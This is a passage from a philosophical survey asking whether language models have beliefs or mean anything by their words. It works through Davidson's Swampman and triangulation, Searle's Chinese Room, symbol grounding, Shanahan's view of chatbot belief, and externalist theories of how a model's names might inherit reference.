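He also denies that we could find out what a device thinks just by reading its program. A program specifies how the device turns some marks into others, but not what the marks refer to. Davidson compares the engineer to a drowsy man who is counting sheep when a few goats slip in. The man has forgotten the words "sheep" and "goat", but he has numbered the animals and can list the goats as 3, 9, 10 and 11. His list is accurate, but it won't help him classify the next animal or generalise that goats have horns. Similarly, an engineer might pick out every state of a machine but have no general way to tell which ones are beliefs. Davidson concludes that we can tell whether a device has beliefs only by trying to interpret its behaviour as we interpret a person's. But his argument is only about what we could learn from the program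 alone. Researchers who train probes also know what a model's input text is about, and they look for internal activity that varies with it.

The most extreme case for the importance of history is Swampman, from Davidson's essay "Knowing One's Own Mind". Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and reduces Davidson, standing nearby, to his elements. By coincidence, the tree turns into his exact physical replica. The replica goes home, appears to greet his friends in English and seems to write articles on radical interpretation. Nobody can tell the difference, but Davidson says that the replica cannot recognise his friends, because it has never met them, that it means nothing by the word "house", because it did not learn the word in any context, and that it has no thoughts at all. On his view, this is because it lacks a suitable causal history, not because its origin was accidental. In a footnote,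 he says that Swampman needs only time to acquire such a history, though he doesn't say how much.

This verdict raises a problem for his interpretationism. An interpreter who met Swampman would understand him at once and could predict his behaviour as well as she could have predicted Davidson's. If being interpretable is enough for having thoughts, Swampman has them. Davidson has to reply that her interpretation is incorrect because it assumes a past that never happened. This reply is consistent, but it makes the correctness of an interpretation depend on facts that need not show in the creature's current behaviour.

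Kuczynski (2005), in *Davidson on Turing*, calls Davidson's argument against Turing fallacious. He agrees that a machine with no causal connection to Plato cannot think about Plato, and he doubts that giving the right responses is enough to make a machine a thinker. But in his view, a machine that lacks some concepts because it lacks causal connections may still be able to think. Someone who dreams of unicorns is thinking, although there are no unicorns to be connected to. A brain in a vat could not think about Socrates, but Kuczynski argues that it could think that a four-legged creature is moving about, because having the concept of a leg means knowing what legs do, and that it could be as good at mathematics as anyone else. If Davidson insisted that a brain without causal connections could not grasp any propositions, Kuczynski would rather stop defining intelligence by a grasp of propositions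 than call Einstein's disembodied twin stupid.

The mathematical example is stronger than the vat or the dream, because ordinary dreamers have met plenty of real animals, and a brain that has always been in a vat is as disputed a case as Swampman. Premise 3 is plausible for "dog" but much less plausible for "prime number", since no mathematician has causally interacted with a prime number. Davidson says that causal contact is necessary only in the most basic cases, and given his holism, he can add that other concepts depend on the basic ones. But he would need to show that a thought about primes depends on thoughts about things like dogs and tables, and he doesn't show this in the essays on machines.

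### Why belief might require the concept of belief

Davidson argues in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982) that thought requires language. In the later essay he discusses an example from Norman Malcolm. A dog chases a cat towards an oak, the cat swerves and climbs a maple, and the dog barks up the oak. Malcolm holds that we would be right to say the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson points out that the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, and asks whether the dog thinks the cat went up the oldest tree in sight. He sees no way to answer, and so doubts that the dog has any definite belief about the tree.

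Davidson accepts that we often have no better way to explain what animals do than by attributing beliefs and desires to them. But someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might also have no better explanation of a missile's path than that it wanted to destroy an aeroplane. This observer would be justified but wrong, because the desire belonged to the people who designed the missile.

Roskies reconstructs the main argument from the two essays.

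1. Anything that has propositional attitudes has beliefs.
2. Anything that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. Anything that has the concept of belief has language.
4. Therefore anything that has propositional attitudes has language.

Having language here includes both speaking and understanding other speakers. Davidson supports premise 2 by appealing to surprise. Being surprised, as in the case of the missing dragon, involves recognising that one was wrong, which is a belief about a belief. He distinguishes surprise from being startled, which requires no such thought.

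Davidson supports premise 3 with what he calls triangulation. Someone bolted to the ground can tell an object's direction but not its distance. If she can move, she can take a second sighting, and the object is where the two lines cross. Davidson thinks another speaker provides the second sighting for thought. When a toddler says "dog", the causes of the word include the dog, the light from the dog and the pattern on the toddler's retina, and nothing about the toddler alone settles which of these the word is about. If his mother is responding to the dog too, and they respond to each other's responses, the dog is the cause they have in common. She also gives him a way to discover error. When he says "dog" and she says "No, a fox", they disagree about the same animal, so one of them must be wrong.

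Davidson concedes that this is not a proof. He needs to show that a creature could get the idea of objective truth only through communication, and he writes, "I confess I do not know how to show this." He offers the comparison with sightings in place of an argument. Roskies objects that creatures could triangulate through joint action, without speech. Roskies also objects that the toddler can use his mother as a second observer only if he already takes her to be part of a world outside himself, which is the idea that triangulation is supposed to explain.

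Her main objection is that "the concept of belief" can mean several things, and that on each reading the evidence from infants and animals counts against one of the premises. On the most demanding reading, a creature with the concept can pass a false-belief test. In a typical test, a child watches a character put a toy away, sees someone move it while the character is out, and has to say where the character will look for it. Most psychologists have thought children start to pass at about four. But children of two and three say things like "I think the ball is under the bed", so premise 2 would deny beliefs to children who are telling us what they believe. Some researchers think infants pass non-verbal versions of the test before they can talk. If those researchers are right, premise 3 is false instead.

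The least demanding reading requires only grasping that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. Roskies cites Karen Wynn's 1992 experiment with five-month-old infants. Wynn put one toy behind a screen, then a second, and lowered the screen to reveal either two toys or one. The infants looked longer when there was one. Monkeys also look longer at unexpected outcomes. If looking longer is a sign of surprise, creatures without language can be surprised.

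Roskies also considers a reading of "concept of belief" between these two, on which a creature must be able to attribute mental states to others. In one experiment, low-ranking primates approached food in the presence of a dominant male only when he could not see it. She admits that the evidence is less clear if the creature must attribute states with the specific character of beliefs. She concludes that Davidson's argument seems good only if "concept of belief" has a weak sense in premise 2 and a strong one in premise 3, which makes the argument invalid.

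Davidson could reply that the infants were startled rather than surprised, and this reply has some force. A radar system that predicts an aircraft's next position, and corrects the prediction when the aircraft turns, also compares an expectation with what it receives and gives priority to what it receives. Few people would say the radar has an idea of reality. So a longer look is weak evidence by itself, and the case for infants has to rest on how it fits with the rest of what they do. But the burden of proof is still on Davidson, because he claims that *no* creature without language can have an idea of reality and admits he has no proof.

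### Testing models for the concept of belief

A language model predicts each token and, in training, adjusts to the one that actually came next. If detecting a failed expectation were enough to have the concept of belief, every such model would have that concept, and so would the radar. Most tests of models therefore aim at something closer to the demanding reading, by checking whether a model can track what characters in a story believe.

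Lenci (2024), in *I don’t Believe they Reason about Beliefs*, quotes Andreas's (2022) suggestion that models sometimes form partial representations of the beliefs and intentions of whoever produced a text, because these help to predict the next word. But a model may also get the right answer without representing anyone's beliefs. For example, it can recognise "Could you pass me the salt?" as a request from the words alone, because the phrasing is so common.

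Lenci and Agnese Lombardi tested ten models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, on indirect requests, threats, sarcasm and similar remarks in stories where the right interpretation depended on what the characters believed. For comparison, 360 people, in twelve groups of thirty, judged the same kinds of material. The researchers then asked the models the same questions with no story, or with a neutral story that had no relevant information about beliefs. If a model favours the same interpretation in all three conditions, its correct answers are no evidence that it used the beliefs in the original story. Lenci's conclusion, given in his title, is sceptical. He describes earlier results as mixed, because models did as well as people or better in some tests but could fail after small changes to a familiar story.

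The newest model in this comparison, GPT-4, dates from 2023, so the results don't show how current models perform. A more lasting problem is that these tests are typed conversations. Even if a model answered every question about false beliefs correctly, Davidson would still ask whether it meant anything by "believes". On his view, a high score would be evidence that the model has the concept of belief only if we already had some other reason to think its words had meaning for it.

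### Applying the argument to current systems

A model trained only on text, with nothing attached, easily produces replies that a reader can interpret. It also resembles Davidson's machine with rules connecting words to other words, except that its rules come from training on what people have written rather than from a programmer. Many of those people had met dogs. Whether this is enough for the model's word "dog" to refer to dogs depends on how reference passes from one user of a word to another. For Davidson, those people's contact with dogs would not be enough for the model itself to mean anything. Someone who has only read about wombats can think about them, but she understands the book because she has seen fur and touched soil. A text-only model has no such experience to build on, since it has learned every word through other words. Akoğlan likewise concludes that sophisticated language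 models have not overcome Davidson's objection. For text-only models, that is a fair reading of Davidson, although mathematics remains the weak point.

A camera meets part of the objection, because an interpreter can now watch whether the system says "dog" when a dog appears. Davidson would then ask how it acquired the ability. If the network learned from photographs of dogs, dogs are among the causes of its use of the word, which he could not say of a machine with an installed response. But he requires learning from *interactions*, and nothing a network does while training on stored photographs affects the dogs in them. Tools make more difference than the camera does. An agent that books a delivery, finds that the parcel hasn't arrived and changes its plan is dealing with the parcel, at least in a limited way. If its developers then train it on the outcome, those dealings become part of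 how it came to use the word "parcel".

A copied network has the causal link to past learning that Swampman lacks, so the Swampman example doesn't make copying an obstacle to thought. The copy responds as it does because the original network learned to, whereas Swampman resembles Davidson by coincidence. Davidson doesn't discuss copied networks himself.

A user who corrects a chatbot can act as the second speaker that triangulation requires. Davidson says that you can't know a person you have never seen, talked to or corresponded with, so he counts correspondence as a way of knowing someone. But triangulation also requires a common object. If a user types that Balzac did not marry in Paris, the model only receives more text about Balzac, and there is no object in front of them both that they can check. If the user instead asks for a sonnet and complains that the ninth line has eleven syllables,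 both are responding to the same line, and the model can count the syllables again. The case that a text-only chatbot shares a world with its users is therefore strongest when they are talking about text.

Even so, many corrections have no lasting effect, because they change the network only if developers use them in later training. Training on human rankings does change the network, but a rater choosing between two answers about dogs is responding to the answers and may never check them against a dog. Davidson thinks communication gives speakers a grasp of objective truth because it depends on their interaction with the world, and he does not think agreement makes an opinion true. Interaction with the world is missing when a rater rewards whatever sounds convincing.

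A warehouse robot controlled by a language model could come closer to meeting all these conditions. Suppose workers correct it when it calls a crate a pallet, and its developers regularly retrain it on those corrections and on what happened when it tried to lift things. Someone who had watched it for a year would know the history that Turing's interrogator lacks. She would still need evidence that the robot could recognise its own mistakes rather than just change its output when someone objects. If a worker corrected it about one crate and it went back unprompted to check two others it had labelled the same morning, that would be the kind of evidence Davidson wants.

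## The view that AI systems have no content of their own

Searle would deny that even the warehouse robot has thoughts, however long its history of corrections, if its computer contributed nothing beyond running a program. Other philosophers and scientists have drawn similar conclusions about language models, arguing that the models learn only from text, lack a speaker's intentions, are not conscious, or take no part in checking whether sentences are true. These arguments rest on different premises, so someone can reject one and accept the others.

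### The Chinese Room

Searle's main example was a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, finds it burnt and storms out without paying. The story doesn't mention whether he ate it, but the program could answer that he didn't, because it stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI held that a program like this literally understands the story.

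Searle tests the claim by imagining that he carries out the program himself. He sits in a locked room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and a set of rules in English. He uses the rules to work out which Chinese symbols to hand out in response to the ones that come in, and he recognises the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the incoming batches a script, a story and questions, and they call what he hands back answers, but he doesn't know this. With practice, his answers become as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, which he understands, but he understands none of the Chinese, even though he does everything the computer does.

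His general argument runs as follows.

1. A program specifies only how to manipulate symbols by their form, or syntax.
2. Thoughts have content, or semantics.
3. As the room shows, manipulating symbols by their form is not sufficient for grasping any content.
4. Therefore running a program is not sufficient for having thoughts.

Searle says that his argument doesn't depend on the details of Schank's program. If the Chinese room ran a language model, Searle, inside it, would multiply and add long lists of numbers for every token instead of matching shapes. Even if he lived long enough to finish, he still wouldn't know what the conversation had been about.

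The systems reply, which Searle heard at Berkeley, is that he is only one part of a system that also includes the rules, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols and do the calculations in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

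This answer is too quick. The man has no idea what the story was about when someone asks him in English, but when someone asks in Chinese, he writes that a customer got a burnt hamburger and left. A defender of the systems reply can say that one head now contains two sets of mental states, and that the English speaker's ignorance is little evidence about the other set. Searle considers this version and insists that the Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". But his opponent denies exactly that, so the man's ignorance can't settle the matter for either side.

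Searle also objects that the systems reply would spread understanding too widely. His stomach processes information at some level of description, so it too would understand something. If an opponent says that the stomach processes food and the room processes information, Searle replies that the Chinese symbols are information only to the people outside. But anyone with an ordinary Chinese dictionary can read the room's answers, including new ones, while someone who wanted to read a stomach's output as answers would have to invent a code to fit each meal.

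The robot reply, which Searle heard at Yale, puts the computer inside a robot with a camera, arms and legs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* links this reply to causal theories of reference, on which a word's reference depends on what its use is causally connected to. Searle points out that the reply gives up the claim that symbol manipulation is enough for understanding. He then imagines himself inside the robot in place of the computer. Some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this and understands no more than before.

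His own ignorance matters much less here. On a causal theory, or on Davidson's, the connection between a symbol and hamburgers is a fact about the robot and its history. The man inside is one component, and he doesn't have to know about that connection, just as a neuron in Ana's brain doesn't have to know about rain. So the thought experiment gives a causal theorist very little reason to abandon the robot reply.

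Searle accepts that machines can think, because he counts brains as thinking machines. He says an artefact with the same causal powers as a brain could think too, perhaps with a different chemistry. He compares intentionality to photosynthesis, which a computer can simulate without making any sugar. But a simulated calculator does produce correct sums, so simulating a process sometimes reproduces it. The question is whether understanding is more like photosynthesis or addition. Searle thinks it is like photosynthesis, but he doesn't say which of the brain's causal powers produce intentionality, so we can't check whether a given chip has them.

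### Learning meaning from text alone

The psychologist Stevan Harnad agreed with Searle that symbol manipulation is not enough, and asked what would have to be added. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. This would be very hard but perhaps possible for someone who already speaks another language, since codebreakers do something similar using their first language and their knowledge of the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone with no first language, because every symbol would lead only to more symbols. Adding the whole of Chinese literature wouldn't help. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols or interpreters' minds.

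Harnad's proposed solution starts with the senses. A system stores copies of the shapes that horses project onto its sensors, and can compare them to tell one horse from another. It then learns which features distinguish horses from mules, donkeys and other things it might confuse with them, and attaches the name "horse" to whatever has those features. It learns "stripes" in the same way. After that, it can learn "zebra" from a description alone:

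"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

A system that had never seen a zebra could recognise its first one, because "zebra" inherits its grounding from the simpler words "horse" and "stripes". Harnad therefore requires sensory grounding only for the elementary words, and a system can learn the rest from text.

Harnad suggested using neural networks to find the distinguishing features, and he held that a network avoids the grounding problem as long as it isn't meant to be a symbol system. The networks in his proposal receive input from the senses. A language model is also a neural network, but if it receives only text, it is in much the same position as the person with the dictionary and the library. A model that has also learned to pick out horses in photographs is better off, at least for the word "horse".

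In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller make a related argument about language models. They claim that a system trained only on linguistic form has "a priori no way to learn meaning", and illustrate this with a thought experiment. Two people on separate islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A brilliant octopus that can't see either island taps the cable and learns to predict how one of them will reply to the other. One day it cuts the cable and answers in that person's place. It manages small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking, and urgently asks for help, mentioning that there are some sticks nearby. The octopus knows nothing about bears or sticks, so it can't give useful advice.

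A current chatbot would have plenty of advice about bears, since people have written a great deal about them. If we read the story as a forecast of what training on text could achieve, it now looks wrong. But Bender and Koller claim that learning meaning from form is impossible in principle. Good advice doesn't refute that claim, because on their view a system could produce the advice without knowing what any of it means.

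The argument depends on two definitions. *Climbing towards NLU* defines a language model as a system trained *only* to predict strings, and meaning as the relation between a linguistic form and communicative intent. The first definition excludes most chatbots now in use, because developers also train them on human rankings and often on images. The second implies that text contains the form but not the intent. A system trained only on text is therefore like a learner who has one column of a bilingual word list and has to work out the other.

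The best reply is that text carries information about the things it describes. People write that bears climb trees because bears do, so a system that predicts text well enough may have to model some of what the text describes. Bender and Koller could answer that different things can share the same structure. If we read that A is north of B and B is north of C, we learn an arrangement, but three floors of a building would fit it too if "north" meant "above". For the reply to work, something else must connect the word "bear" to bears, such as reference inherited from writers who had met them, or a function that training gives to the model's internal states.

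### The argument from missing intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reject an assumption we have made so far, that when Frankish's chatbot wrote that Balzac married in Berdychiv, the sentence meant what it would mean in a biography.

1. An expression has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has suitable communicative intentions and other attitudes.
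2. Language models have no such intentions or attitudes.
3. Therefore the outputs of language models have no meaning.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for the first premise with ambiguity. Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she is referring to that kind of bat. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though every listener had good reason to interpret it differently. A speaker's intention also determines the standard for words like "tall". If Sita says that a five-year-old boy who measures 130 centimetres is tall, she is right if she means tall for his age and wrong if she means tall for a human being.

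Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that intentions matter even for words that are not ambiguous, because any string of sounds or marks could belong to infinitely many possible languages. "There is something in the boot" is about a car in British English and about footwear in Canadian English, and Sita's intention determines which variety she is speaking. Such intentions can be implicit, since few speakers could state the conventions they follow. Sita has separate concepts for the animal and the equipment, and when she uses "bat" for the animal, her implicit intention consists in a thought containing the animal concept leading her to say the word.

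They argue that models lack even implicit intentions. The software that splits text into tokens does so for efficiency rather than by meaning, and it gives "bat" the same code in both senses. The same type of network can process protein sequences or brain scans, and nothing in it marks its data as language. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she draws on beliefs about a train and a station. They say a model has no memories of Jackson Heights, only stored information about which tokens tend to occur together.

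The point about "bat" holds only for the first step of processing. Later layers revise the token's numbers to fit its context, so "bat" in a sentence about caves can have quite different numbers from "bat" in a sentence about cricket. Nothing in the network marks its data as language, but that doesn't prove much, since neurons don't carry labels either. Inferring what a model has stored about Jackson Heights just from its training on token prediction would commit what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

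Hattiangadi and Schoubye can argue more generally that any set of number lists is open to endless interpretations, however finely it separates the two kinds of bat. This is true, but it raises the same question about Sita. Her word gets its meaning from her concept, and something must make that concept about flying mammals. If it is her causal history or the way she uses the concept, we need to know why a model's states could not get content in a similar way. Hattiangadi and Schoubye take the content of her concepts for granted, so their argument relies on a theory of mental content that they don't supply.

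The first premise is also open to doubt. When software at a railway station assembles the announcement that the 9:15 to Leeds will leave from platform 4, nobody at that moment intends to say so. Yet the sentence has a meaning, which passengers understand when they hurry to platform 4. If that meaning comes from the engineers who recorded the phrases, then the intentions behind a meaningful sentence need not belong to whatever produces it. Some philosophers think that models' sentences likewise get their meaning from human writers.

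Hattiangadi and Schoubye apply their conclusion even to the word "and", arguing that its role in inference alone doesn't give it its meaning. We can infer "A and B" from the two sentences separately, and infer either of them from "A and B". An electrical circuit can have the same structure, giving a high voltage only when both inputs are high. They conclude that following this pattern counts as meaning "and" only if what is joined already expresses propositions.

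Hattiangadi and Schoubye adapt an example from Hilary Putnam to explain why outputs they consider meaningless are still useful. An ant crawling across sand happens to leave a trail that looks like a sentence about a bat. Someone who sees the trail may read it automatically, even if she knows that an ant made it. She is in effect pretending that a competent speaker wrote it, and Hattiangadi and Schoubye call what she finds there *ersatz meaning*. Now suppose a user asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly, and it replies that a bat is a mammal with the ability to fly. On their view, there is no fact about what "bat" means in the reply. The user takes it to mean the animal because only that reading answers the question and it is more likely to teach her something.

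This explains why readers settle on the animal, but not why chatbots' sentences, read this way, are so often true, when an ant's trails would not be. The explanation has to involve the training text, whose writers knew about bats. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can accept this and compare a model to an instrument, since we can learn a tree's age from its rings even though the rings assert nothing. They grant that such knowledge would not come from testimony and leave open exactly how people acquire it.

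### Consciousness as the source of content

Defenders of phenomenal intentionality hold that all original content comes from conscious experience. Terence Horgan and John Tienson argued for this view in 2002, and Uriah Kriegel, Angela Mendelovici and David Bourget have developed versions of it. One motivation is that experience seems to present things to us without an interpreter's help. If a brain in a vat had exactly the experience Ana has when she looks at the sky, it would seem to that brain that there were dark clouds overhead.

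Another argument starts from a problem of Quine's. Whenever a rabbit runs past, so do its attached parts. Ana's behaviour and her causal contact with rabbits therefore seem compatible both with her thinking about rabbits and with her thinking about rabbit parts. Yet she is surely thinking about rabbits. Defenders of phenomenal intentionality say that what it is like for her to have the thought makes it about rabbits. If so, nothing in a system with no experience would settle what it was thinking about, and any content we found in it would depend on us. Kriegel allows that unconscious states have content, but only derivatively, through how an ideal interpreter would interpret them.

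It is doubtful that experience can determine what a thought is about. Many people who try to compare a thought about a rabbit with one about attached rabbit parts find that the words differ but the mental image is much the same. If they are right, experience does not solve Quine's problem. The view also has trouble with beliefs like Ana's about the rain while she is on the phone. If such a belief has content only because she *could* consciously think it, then much of the mind has content without current experience.

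The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes how critics can reject Searle's link between understanding and consciousness. Running a program might produce understanding without consciousness, and a robot might be conscious without understanding any natural language. Someone who accepts the link still has to show that current models are not conscious, and there is no agreed test for that. The phenomenal view therefore replaces one disputed question with another that is at least as hard.

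### Taking part in the practice of truth

In *Talking About Large Language Models*, Murray Shanahan (2022) of Imperial College London imagines Alice asking which country is south of Rwanda. Bob, a person, and BOT, a simple chatbot, both answer Burundi. Unlike BOT, Bob knows that Alice will hear his answer and may come to believe it, and he can look at a map, ask someone who knows the region or argue the point, and change his mind if he turns out to be wrong.

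Shanahan separates the network from the chatbot built around it. The network only models which words are likely to follow others, and knowing that "Burundi" is likely to come next is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. Similarly, someone can know that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" without knowing any fact about stars. Shanahan therefore considers it a category mistake to ascribe beliefs to the bare network. He thinks we can sensibly ask whether the whole chatbot has beliefs, but answers that a simple one doesn't, because it can't use "true" and "false" in all the ways people do, and that it contains knowledge roughly as an encyclopedia does.

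Training on human rankings doesn't change Shanahan's verdict, because it only makes the model produce likely words that raters would approve of. Adding images may not be enough either, because a system might say "dog" in response to a kennel. Shanahan also discusses SayCan, a robot in which a language model suggests steps such as finding a sponge, while a separate module uses the sensors to judge which steps are feasible. He remains cautious, because the language model learned its words from text and not by talking to people while doing things with them. But he doesn't rule out belief in principle. If a system formed hypotheses about an image, checked them and retrained itself to avoid the false ones, he thinks talk of its beliefs would be less problematic.

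Shanahan's claim that a network's internal mechanisms cannot be sensitive to truth is less secure than his description of BOT. He bases it on the network's lack of access to anything outside text. But checking whether 17 × 23 is 391 doesn't require looking at the world, and a network could learn to calculate. Shanahan himself finds it harder to say whether models reason than whether they believe, because the validity of an inference doesn't depend on what its sentences are about. His argument also applies much less clearly to agents that run code, consult sources and revise their answers, as many now do. By his own standard, we would have to examine how each system works.

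Some readers took the paper to reduce language models to mere predictors. In a short 2024 note, Shanahan rejected that reading and said he was concerned with the use of words, not with metaphysics. He makes a similar point in a footnote to the original paper, where he explains that asking whether a system "really" believes something means asking whether we would still want to use the word once we knew more about the system. In 2023, he and two colleagues had proposed describing a chatbot as playing a character, which lets people talk about the character's beliefs without literally ascribing them to the network.

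### How far each argument reaches

If the arguments succeeded, they would have the following consequences for a model's sentences, its internal states and its attitudes.

| Argument | Sentences | Internal states | Beliefs and other attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Room | Only the content that people give them | No content from running the program | None from running the program |
| Symbol grounding and the octopus | The model means nothing by them | No content in symbols learned from text alone | None that depend on understanding words |
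| Missing intentions | No meaning, only ersatz meaning | No information about what words refer to | No communicative intentions or beliefs about meaning |
| Phenomenal intentionality | No original content, if the model is not conscious | No original content, if the model is not conscious | No original attitudes, if the model is not conscious |
| Practice of truth | No verdict | Information, as in an encyclopedia | No beliefs in a bare predictor or simple chatbot |

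Only Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that the sentence about Berdychiv has even derived meaning. Shanahan takes no position on meaning, so someone could accept everything he says about belief and still hold that the chatbot's sentence is about Balzac and is true.

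## The view that AI outputs inherit their meaning from human language

Several philosophers think that a chatbot's word "Balzac" refers to the novelist through the people who wrote its training text. People alive today refer to him in much the same way, because they learned his name from others, who had learned it from others in turn, back to those who knew him. If these philosophers are right, the chatbot's sentence about Balzac and Berdychiv refers to the novelist whether or not the chatbot has a mind. They rely on externalism, the view that content depends partly on causal and social relations to the world, and especially on the account of names that Saul Kripke presented in lectures in 1970.

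### Causal chains, Twin Earth and the ant

Many philosophers before Kripke thought that a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions that speakers associate with it. Kripke objected that speakers often know too little about a person to single them out, or have false beliefs about them. Someone who knows only that Cicero was a Roman orator can refer to Cicero, although Rome had many orators. Someone who thinks that Einstein invented the atomic bomb has a false belief about Einstein, not a belief about whoever did invent it. On Kripke's account, a name starts with an act of naming, which he calls a baptism. The people present pass the name on, and each later speaker refers to whatever the previous one referred to, even if what they were told about it was wrong.

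Hilary Putnam argued for a similar view of words for substances. He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the clear liquid in its rivers is a compound called XYZ instead of H₂O. In 1750, before anyone could tell the two apart chemically, a speaker on Earth and her double on Twin Earth would have said all the same things about what they both called "water". Putnam held that her word still referred to H₂O and her double's to XYZ, because those were the liquids around them.

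We can adapt the story to language models. Suppose that the libraries of the two planets matched letter for letter in 1750, and that developers trained a network on each, with the same settings and the same starting values. The two networks would be identical. An externalist can still say that "water" refers to H₂O in one network's replies and to XYZ in the other's, because the people who wrote the two libraries used the word for different liquids. This helps with the worry that a text can fit more than one arrangement of things, as when "north" might mean "above", because the text's history can determine what it is about even if the text alone does not. But this also means that nobody could discover what "water" refers to just by inspecting the network.

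The ant in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument also comes from Putnam. In his version, the ant's trail happens to look like a caricature of Winston Churchill. Putnam denied that the ant had depicted Churchill, since it had never seen him and had no intention of drawing him. Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, describe how Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply the idea to models. Some ants leave a path that spells "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend called Luke texts the same sentence. Luke has said something false about the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved incompleteness, but the ants have said nothing. Mandelkern and Linzen cautiously liken a model's output to Luke's message. The model learned "Peano" from text in which people used the word to refer to Peano, and Luke may well have learned it from the same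 kind of text.

### Whether the chain needs an intention

A name can also come to refer to something other than what its chain leads back to. If a woman names her dog Castro after the Cuban leader, the name reached her through a chain that leads back to him, but she uses it to refer to the dog. To deal with such cases, Kripke required each speaker to intend to refer to the same thing as the people she got the name from. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, points out that this brings back the question of whether a model has intentions, which externalism seemed to avoid. If every link in the chain needs an intention, we have to answer that question before we can say that the model's names refer.

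Koch (2025), in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, answers that the intention serves to keep the reference constant, and that something else could do this instead. He thinks a model's design does it, because developers build the network to use words as its training text uses them. He assumes throughout that models have no mental states. His claim is about what their words refer to, and he leaves aside what a model might mean by them.

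Wheeler (2025), in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, objects that Koch has misunderstood training. He says the network uses the text only as data about which words tend to follow which, much as a researcher might count how often "and" occurs in philosophy books without considering what Kant meant. The comparison fails because shuffling the words of a book doesn't change the number of "ands", while a model trained on shuffled books would produce shuffled prose. Wheeler himself thinks that training gives a model an implicit semantics, and part of his evidence against Koch is ChatGPT's own description of how it works. He thinks meaning comes from the designers, who intended to build something that answers questions truly. He gives the example of his bank's automatic messages to "Samuel", which can refer to him and not to his son of the same name, although no one at the bank has either of them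 in mind.

Pepp, in *Reference without intentions in large language models* (2025), draws on Kripke and his contemporary Keith Donnellan and drops the requirement that a speaker intend to preserve a name's reference. This is fairly plausible even for people. A man who overhears strangers discussing Botticelli, and thinks Botticelli is a kind of pasta, can report that they were talking about Botticelli without intending to preserve the reference. But an account without this requirement still has to explain how "Castro" can refer to a dog with that name. The surrounding words might determine the reference, since a reply about leads and fleas that mentions Castro is presumably not about the Cuban leader.

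Grindrod thinks that much of the debate has applied theories of mental content when it should have used theories of linguistic meaning. He agrees that a network trained only to predict words fails the usual tests for mental content. But users of a language rely on a system of meanings that already exists, so the conditions for using a word meaningfully may be easier to meet. He tries out two theories of linguistic meaning.

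Gareth Evans criticised Kripke's condition with the example of Madagascar. The name once belonged to part of the African mainland, and Marco Polo, who meant to use it as others did, mistakenly applied it to the island. By Kripke's condition, it should still refer to the mainland. Evans later described names as belonging to practices, each with a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. Producers deal with the bearer directly and can add to the information, while consumers only draw on it. Everyone now alive is a consumer of the name "Aristotle". Grindrod argues that language models are consumers of all the names they use, which makes them real users of names but dependent on people to keep the names attached to their bearers. This fits a text-only model well. An agent that takes readings from a particular weather station might be a producer, at least for that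 station's name.

Evans still required speakers to intend to take part in a particular practice, mainly because several things can share a name. Grindrod drops this requirement too, and suggests that how a conversation continues could settle which one the name refers to.

His other theory comes from Ruth Millikan, who explains what words mean by why people keep reproducing them. People keep using declarative sentences because they often give hearers true beliefs by corresponding to how things are. A particular sentence inherits this function from its ancestors even if it fails to perform it, just as a heart that has stopped still has the function of pumping blood. No thought needs to accompany the sentence. Grindrod argues that a model's sentences have the same ancestry, because the model has learned when people use which words, and the functions of the words partly explain that pattern.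 The ant's trail has no such ancestry. He presents both theories as respectable options without claiming that either is correct, and he admits that words such as "that" remain a problem, because their reference often depends on a gesture or on what the speaker has in mind.

### How a new sentence can inherit meaning

Most sentences a model produces are not copies, so an account of inherited meaning has to cover more than names. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, give such an account as part of a view they call bibliotechnism. On this view, language models are cultural technologies, like libraries and printing presses, and have no beliefs, desires or intentions. The psychologist Alison Gopnik had already compared them to libraries.

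Lederman and Mahowald distinguish basic from derivative meaning. When a biographer writes "Shakespeare was born in 1564", her words have basic meaning because an agent with beliefs, desires and intentions produced them directly. The same words on a photocopy have derivative meaning. Even if the page blows into a faulty photocopier and is copied by accident, the name on the copy still refers to Shakespeare. This distinction is among written words, so it differs from the one between original and derived content. For Searle, even the biographer's sentence gets its content from her thoughts.

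A program could pick words one at a time, at random, from a large collection of texts. Each word it printed would refer to whatever the original referred to, as a photocopied word does, but the program would not copy whatever binds words together. Very occasionally it would print "Shakespeare was born in 1564". Lederman and Mahowald judge that this string would mean nothing as a whole, because its words came together by luck.

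A slightly better program takes a sentence and replaces each name with another at random. Given the sentence about Shakespeare, it might print "Plato was born in 1564", which is false but perfectly meaningful, even if no one has ever written it before. Here the structure comes from the human original as well as the words. To check whether a program passes on some feature P of its source text in this way, Lederman and Mahowald suggest a rough test:

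- If the source text had P, would the output reliably have P?
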